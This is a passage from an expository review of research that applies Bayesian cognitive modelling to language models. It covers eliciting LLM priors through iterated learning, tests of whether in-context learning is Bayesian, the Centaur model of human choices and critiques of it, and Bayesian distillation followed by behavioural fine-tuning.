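Language models are about as hard to inspect as people, so psychologists have begun to study them with the same methods. A Bayesian analysis predicts that a model trained on text will favor answers that are common in text, even when only one answer is correct. In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the right answer was 30 than when it was 29. The number 30 appears more than four times as often as 29 in ordinary text.

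In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used iterated learning, in which each learner's answers become the next learner's data. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the answer and asked again in a new conversation. They ran 100 chains of 12 questions each for life spans and did the same for film grosses, pharaohs' reigns and several other quantities. If GPT-4 draws its answers from a posterior, the answers should end up following its prior.

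For all six everyday quantities, the most common answers at the end of the chains matched the peak of the prior that earlier researchers had found in people. The comparison was made by eye because the human priors were available only as graphs. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people did.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior could predict other answers, which is the right kind of test, but the improvement over a flat prior was small. They recovered a prior for causal strength by asking GPT-4 how strongly a protein affects a gene, then used it to predict new judgments about different numbers of DNA samples. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions correlated with the new judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlation was 0.79 with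 the recovered prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

But GPT-4, like people, may not sample its answers from a posterior. In a coin task, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten flips were heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A computer then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted proportion of heads, and the result was used in the next round. These chains of rounds mostly ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 expected coins to always land on the same side.

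Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the learner has no prior and just repeats the share of heads it saw. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100, and the next ten flips, generated at that rate, may give 6 heads or 8. The number of heads drifts by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there because a prediction of all tails or all heads generates only more of the same. The average over many chains doesn't change, so if they start at 7 heads, 70% end at all heads and 30% at all tails. This looks like the effect of a strong prior but comes entirely from the procedure.

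A true prior should not depend on the starting point, so Cui and Yu varied it. One of their six models, GPT-4o mini, behaved like the learner with no prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 reached the same result from every starting point, but none of them favored the two extremes. Both Claude models favored fair coins. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 each ended near one extreme, apparently because they avoided predicting the other. For life spans, all six models passed the test. A recovered prior is therefore meaningful only for some tasks and models, which researchers can identify by varying the starting point.

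Researchers can also prompt a language model for its prior directly. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a method for checking whether the model uses that stated prior when it learns from examples.

### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian inference?

Iterated learning with a language model makes sense only if in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt, resembles Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) with the first Bayesian account, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argue that because documents have topics and formats, a model has to infer that a text is a short biography to predict its next word. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same ability lets the model infer that the next name also needs a nationality.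 Its prediction is then a posterior predictive, with the possible concepts as hypotheses and the prompt as data.

For instance, suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to two concepts, nationality and occupation, and an example such as "Albert Einstein was German" is 16 times as probable if the concept is nationality. One such example raises the probability of nationality to 94%, and a second raises it to 99.6%.

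Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if the concepts differ enough from one another and the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. The proof covers an artificial kind of text but allows prompts to differ somewhat from the training documents. In experiments with such text, both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt. Later theory, such as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), derives limits on performance from the model's uncertainty about which task it faces. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use.

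Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called the martingale property. When the order of observations doesn't matter, imagining future data should not change a learner's prediction on average, because imagined data contain no new information. The marble learner with a = 1 has this property. After one black marble, she gives the next one a 2/3 chance of being black. If she imagines a black one, her prediction for the marble after that rises to 3/4, and if she imagines a white one, it falls to 1/2. The average is

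2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is where she started.

Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue simple random sequences, such as coin flips, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same on average. The predictions did so over short continuations but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

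That conclusion holds for a learner who assumes that order doesn't matter. But order nearly always matters in text, and a Bayesian learner who suspected that the coin might change over time could drift as well. Long strings of random flips are also rare in training text, so the argument that training leads to the Bayesian answer barely applies to them. Still, the test is evidence against assuming that a language model makes the same predictions as the simple Bayesian model a researcher has in mind, and iterated learning depends on that assumption. Two years later, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) still calls it a central question whether these predictions amount to coherent Bayesian updating.

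In results from 2026, how well models follow Bayes' rule depends heavily on how they reach their answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models violated the rule when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they gave nearly exact posteriors for problems that a formula can solve, and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they handled problems with no such formula. This ability is considerable, but it doesn't support the idea that models do Bayesian inference implicitly. A student who works out a posterior on paper knows Bayes' rule, but may not have intuitions that follow it. A model that writes and runs a program is also doing much the same as the system that wrote programs about Kay's shoulder.

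Other recent studies found that language models update their beliefs poorly in longer or messier tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing strategic games updated in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but less well as the interaction went on. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model overreacted to new data, and that giving the models prior information helped little. Llama made the same error when it reversed its judgment of an athlete after one loss. People in urn tasks, by contrast, revise their beliefs too little, so a language model is a doubtful stand-in for how people update, even if its background knowledge is humanlike.

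*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) finds closer agreement. GPT-4o and Claude, like people, gave posteriors broadly in line with the priors and likelihoods they had stated. But 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, meaning the models treated the evidence as impossible under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero, so these answers hardly test whether the models combine a prior with data.

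### What a borrowed prior can explain

Language models learn from text written by people with human biases, so it is not surprising that a language model proposes "powers of 2" before "powers of 2 except 32". The training text may also contain the tests themselves, since the number game appears in textbooks and the tug-of-war task is widely published. Wong and colleagues invented their canoe races partly for this reason, and Llama alone did worse on them, relative to the programs, than it did on tug-of-war. Memorized answers can't easily explain the success of Ellis's model, because GPT-4 alone predicted people's answers poorly, but the model's proposed hypotheses may still draw on published accounts of the number game.

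A prior taken from a language model may also be too accurate to predict people's judgments. GPT-4's prior for pharaohs' reigns reflects what historians have written, but the students who overestimated the reigns were relying on something else, so a model of those students would predict their answers better with their mistaken prior. Language models' priors could diverge further from people's as the models produce more of the text that later models learn from. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats a model trained on its predecessor's output as the next learner in an iterated learning chain, and cites a proof that such chains strengthen the learner's existing biases if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

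The more basic objection is that borrowing a bias from a language model doesn't explain where the bias came from. Ellis writes that "we do not actually explain how the bottom-up process works" (the step that proposes hypotheses) or how anyone learns it. Zhu and Griffiths likewise say it is unclear how language models acquire humanlike priors from text. Even a full answer would describe a learner that reads thousands of times more words than a child hears.

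Defenders can reply that the method solves a different problem, that of making Bayesian models usable on open-ended questions. No researcher can list everything that might matter in ordinary life, and a handwritten model can't include the effect of an energy drink unless someone thought of energy drinks in advance. Using a language model can also make Bayesian models easier to test. Llama wrote its programs without access to the judges' answers, so the prior came from a source other than the data it had to predict, and nobody could adjust it separately for each question. Ellis's tuned prior fits better but lacks this advantage.

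To explain how people acquire these biases, researchers would need a source of hypotheses that had learned from the kind of experience a child has. A network trained on about as many words as a child hears would be a fairer choice than GPT-4, but the networks in the BabyLM Challenge learned too poorly from examples in a prompt to propose rules this way.

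## Neural networks and Bayesian models fitted to human answers

Language models pick up human biases indirectly, from what people write. Researchers can also train a network on people's responses in experiments. This takes a lot of data, because people's answers are noisy and a flexible network can mistake noise for a pattern. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin et al., 2019) argued that the shortage of data was the main obstacle to predicting human decisions with machine learning, and called for larger datasets and for networks with suitable inductive biases.

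### Choices between gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. A problem might offer a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble has the higher expected value, 3.2 points, but a person may still prefer the certain 3 points. Economists explain this with a utility function u(x), the subjective value of a payoff x. If u is the square root, the certain 3 points have a utility of √3 ≈ 1.73, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.8 × √4 = 1.6.

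Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn the curve u from people's choices instead of choosing a formula for it. Their first model kept the rule that a gamble's value is the sum of u(x) times probability over its outcomes, and later models relaxed this rule step by step. The second also learned how people distort probabilities, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The least constrained network received every payoff and probability and could combine them in any way. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the majority's preferred gamble on problems it wasn't trained on.

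| Model | What it learns from people's choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | How people value payoffs and distort probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of several simple curves | 84.15% |

The unconstrained network did better partly because people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which the first two models rule out. But such a network's predictions are hard to explain. Peterson and colleagues therefore examined the problems on which prospect theory did worst, and used them to design the readable model in the last row. It has two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and small networks set the blend for each problem. One curve gives losses more weight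 than gains, and one weighting exaggerates small probabilities, as earlier theorists had proposed.

With only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the networks generally predicted choices less accurately than theories written by people. With more data, the networks predicted better than the theories, as one would expect if strong biases help mainly when data are scarce. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* notes that these choices came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, whereas choices on an earlier set of 150 problems came from 446 people in laboratories. A network fitted to online choices will also learn any carelessness typical of online participants.

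These problems state all the odds, so the results show how people choose but not how they learn from examples.

### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur covers many more tasks, including some that involve learning. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Psych-101. This dataset contains written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions, then everything one participant saw and chose. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained added weights, 0.15% as many, to predict the participants' choices.

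For people left out of the training, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for the particular tasks. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, for the choices people actually made. Centaur did better than the specialized model in all but one of the experiments compared.

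Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in three experiments that differed from those in its training data. The first replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, the second added a third option to a two-option game, and the last tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not cover.

Like Peterson's unconstrained network, Centaur can help researchers improve a readable theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule to explain these choices, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule mispredicted, in all of which people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz's team replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies,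 which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

### Learning the task or the participant's habits

Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, which may allow it to predict the next one well without using the rest of the transcript. Suppose a participant repeats her previous choice 80% of the time. A program that uses only this tendency, with no account of why she repeats herself, has an average log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random between two options.

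Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could predict choices better than specialized models even when the transcript contained no task. In other experiments, Centaur did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four. When they kept only the earlier choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

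The result with choices alone is good evidence for a shortcut on those two tasks, but the other two results are weaker evidence. A transcript without instructions may still contain sentences such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree", which reveal much of the task. The order to answer "J" is a poor test of a model trained to predict people, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who does not obey it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts on all four tasks, so it was using some of the deleted information.

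Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur differently, by letting it make all the choices itself. In their game, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People switch machines within several rounds of the swap. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. A program that usually repeats the last choice can predict most rounds of a real player's game and still fail this test.

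Another game was designed to measure whether people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and they do. Binz's team had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this game and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that its behavior did not show this effect.

Other critics doubt that better predictions would help much. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, an earlier critic of Bayesian models, found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that successful prediction is not explanation, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even if they didn't come from a mind. This last objection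 applies to most flexible networks, including the ones Peterson trained. It is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory, but researchers can still use Centaur to find the weak points of theories.

### Later tests of the shortcut

Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), but they have since published a new test. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations even on tasks absent from its training. This suggests that Centaur learned something more general than the quirks of particular experiments, although habits such as repeating a choice could also carry over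 to new tasks.

The same study found that training a raw language model to be an assistant usually makes it slightly worse at predicting people. Researchers who take priors from chat models such as GPT-4 may therefore be using a less humanlike source than the raw models.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut more thoroughly. They fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on Psych-101, then gave eight of the models transcripts from 27 experiments with information removed. The table shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, so 0% means they did no better than guessing.

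| What the transcript contains | Advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Vague placeholders, such as "a shape", for what people saw and the feedback they got | −12% |
| Earlier choices and minimal instructions | −26% |

These models clearly used what participants had seen and been told. According to Oh and Gobet, earlier choices alone don't explain the models' success, although the shortcut that Xie and Zhu reported appeared on two of the tasks.

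The negative scores call for some caution because the altered transcripts look unlike anything in the training data, which may have caused part of the drop. A model could score 0% by guessing when information is missing, so a score below 0% means it made confident predictions that were wrong. A fairer test of how much information earlier choices carry would train a separate network on those choices alone.

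The study also shows that Centaur's size contributes little on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion weights matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur when it was given enough additional trainable weights. Larger models did better on 18 new experiments, but only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet recommend using such networks to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, but only in the kinds of experiment found in the training data.

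### Imitating a Bayesian model first

In August 2026, Lake and colleagues presented a method that needs far fewer human answers and gives the researcher more control over what the network learns. They call it Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning, or BBT, and it has two stages:

1. A network with 30 million weights learns to imitate a Bayesian model. The researchers repeatedly draw a hypothesis from the model's prior, use it to generate examples and a question, and train the network to give the right answer.
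2. The researchers fine-tune the network on people's answers. They keep the weights from the point at which it best predicts a separate set of human answers.

Distillation trains the network to approximate the posterior predictive, as other kinds of meta-learning do. Fine-tuning can then change anything, including the prior, the likelihood and whether the network follows Bayes' rule. The network also has less opportunity to use Centaur's shortcut, because it first has to learn the task. When it predicts a person's answer, it receives the examples that person studied but none of their earlier answers, with a small exception in one task.

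In the number game, the network imitated Tenenbaum's Bayesian model almost perfectly after the first stage, with a correlation of 0.997 between their predictions. For fine-tuning, the researchers used yes-or-no answers to 255 sets of example numbers, which Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi had published in 2016. They trained the network on 178 of these sets, used 26 to decide when to stop, and tested it on the remaining 51.

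The table compares predictions for the 51 test sets. The correlation and the typical error measure how closely each model's predicted probability of "yes" matches the share of people who said yes. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

| Model | Correlation | Typical error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 | −31,333 |
| Network, imitation only | 0.65 | 0.307 | −31,436 |
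| Network, human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 | −31,465 |
| Bayesian model with a refitted prior (5,085 parameters) | 0.67 | 0.301 | −31,419 |
| Bayesian model with refitted prior and likelihood (518,569 parameters) | 0.78 | 0.166 | −28,737 |
| Network, both stages (BBT) | 0.81 | 0.153 | −28,158 |

Tenenbaum's model had accounted for 91% of the variance in his eight players' ratings, while a correlation of 0.66 corresponds to only about 44%. The two figures come from different kinds of judgment, but the drop suggests that the model's early success depended partly on well-chosen examples.

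The network trained only on human answers had a lower correlation than the Bayesian model but a smaller typical error. It had apparently learned roughly how often people say yes, but not which numbers they say yes to.

### What the refitted Bayesian models show

BBT might have done better simply because it was fitted to people's answers and Tenenbaum's model was not. Lake and colleagues therefore fitted two versions of the Bayesian model to the same 178 sets. The first had an adjustable prior for each of the 5,084 hypotheses, plus a lapse rate. It did no better than the original on new sets, and its log-likelihood was slightly worse.

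The examples 66 and 78 show why a new prior might not be enough. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so after two examples the size principle favors "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" only 5%. People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them less compelling. A much higher prior for even numbers would correct this case, but it would also change the predictions for every other set of even numbers.

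The second version could also change the likelihood. Each hypothesis became an adjustable distribution over the numbers, and a number could partly belong to it. This version achieved about four fifths of BBT's improvement in log-likelihood over the original model. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a neural network, but it did require giving up Tenenbaum's strict sets. A hypothesis that starts as "multiples of 6" may no longer represent that set after fitting.

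BBT was still ahead by 579 points. This may be because even the second version treats examples as independent, so each one shifts belief by a fixed factor regardless of the others. A network can respond to combinations of examples, such as two numbers that share a last digit. But the researchers also trained the network and the Bayesian model differently, so we can't tell from the gap which difference mattered. In an informal test, Lake and colleagues let the Bayesian model sharpen or flatten its whole posterior. This made little difference, so a general tendency to under-react to evidence is unlikely to be the main explanation.

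### How fine-tuning changed the network

To find out what the network had learned from people, Lake and colleagues approximated its answers with a weighted mixture of Tenenbaum's hypotheses:

P(yes to x) ≈ (1 − γ) × Σ w(h) × [1 if x belongs to h, otherwise 0] + γ × 0.5

Here w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, and γ is the share of answers treated as random guesses. The weights were fitted to the network's answers for all numbers from 1 to 100, with a penalty for spreading weight over many hypotheses.

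After the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 89%. In the mixture for the fine-tuned network, "multiples of 8" had a weight of 0.26, "ends in 8" 0.24 and "even" 0.17, with the rest on other hypotheses. If we ignore those others and the random guesses, the network's probability of "yes" is 0.67 for 88, which fits all three rules, 0.43 for 16, 0.41 for 18 and 0.17 for 22. The original model gives "ends in 8" a probability of zero because 80 doesn't end in 8, but people seem to find the rule attractive. The network failed to predict that people also tended to accept the other numbers in the 80s.

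The researchers applied the same analysis to 1,600 computer-generated sets of examples. After fine-tuning, "even", "odd" and "ends in" a given digit more often best described the network's answers, while powers and multiples lost influence. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal activity, sets of examples that had been grouped under other rules also moved into the regions for even numbers and for last digits.

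As a check, Lake and colleagues tried the method on the network before fine-tuning, when they knew which rule had generated each set. The method recovered the exact rule for 97.1% of the sets from mathematical rules, but only 1.9% of those from intervals, since many intervals are nearly identical. The method is also limited to the hypotheses Tenenbaum listed. If people rely on a rule outside that list, it will appear in the analysis as a mixture of listed rules.

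### Logical rules, categories and instructions

Lake and colleagues used the same network design for three other tasks. The table gives the log-likelihood of people's answers in the test data.

| Task | Bayesian model | Imitation only | Human answers only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules ("wudsy") | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Shepard's categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
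| Invented instructions | Not computed | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

For the logical rules from Piantadosi and colleagues' experiment, the network trained in both stages predicted people's answers better than any of the 21 Bayesian models in the original study. In all five runs, fine-tuning also helped on 11 concepts left out of the fine-tuning data. It moved the network toward simpler rules. When the true rule was "the largest blue object", for example, the network gave more weight to plain "blue", as some people did. The original Bayesian model had treated about half of the labels as random. Lake and colleagues distilled a model with no noise and left people's errors for fine-tuning, so the network could learn that some wrong rules are more tempting than others.

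In the category task, which Roger Shepard and colleagues introduced in 1961, people sort eight objects that vary in shape, color and size. Some categories depend on one feature and others on more complicated rules. The researchers fine-tuned the network on data from younger and older adults and gave it each person's age group. It reproduced the age difference but was too accurate. Its simulated answers were 86.9% correct for younger adults and 77.7% for older adults, while the real participants scored 78.6% and 65.9%. A network fine-tuned on another research group's study of the same task predicted these participants almost as well, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the details of one experiment.

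The instructions task came from Lake and Baroni's study, in which people learned nonsense words that stood for colors or rearranged them. For the new network, researchers collected answers from 166 new participants on eight sets of rules, then tested it on the original set. It scored −343.6, compared with −349.2 for the earlier network, whose practice tasks included hand-designed errors. This is a tie by Lake and Baroni's standard, which requires a difference of at least 8. The result is important because the new network learned the errors from data.

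The network did not learn people's habits in the right proportions. The habit of turning each word into one circle accounted for 24% of people's errors but 44% of the network's. Another habit, keeping the circles in the same order as the words when a rule required reversing them, appeared in 23% of people's relevant errors and only 7% of the network's.

### A handwritten starting point

In all four tasks, the network trained only on human answers had the worst log-likelihood, and the best network had first been trained to imitate a handwritten Bayesian model, then trained on human answers. Training on human answers corrected the biases written into the Bayesian model but did not replace them.

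It is less clear how much the content of the handwritten prior mattered. Imitation also gives a network 100,000 or more practice problems, from which it can learn what the task is and how to use examples. A network that starts with a few hundred sets of human answers has to learn all of this from those answers. In Goodale and colleagues' experiments, practice on complex artificial languages helped about as much as practice on simple ones. The number game may be similar, so a quite different prior could have worked equally well. Distilling several competing Bayesian models and fine-tuning each in the same way, as Lake and colleagues suggest, would test this. They noticed informally that broad priors and noise-free likelihoods tended to give better results, so the best starting point may not be the most accurate model of people.

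The second stage also relies on adults who already have the biases in question. Lake and colleagues' procedure does not describe how people acquire these biases. To study that, they propose replacing both stages. They would first distill only structure that could plausibly be innate, then train the network on video from cameras that children wear.
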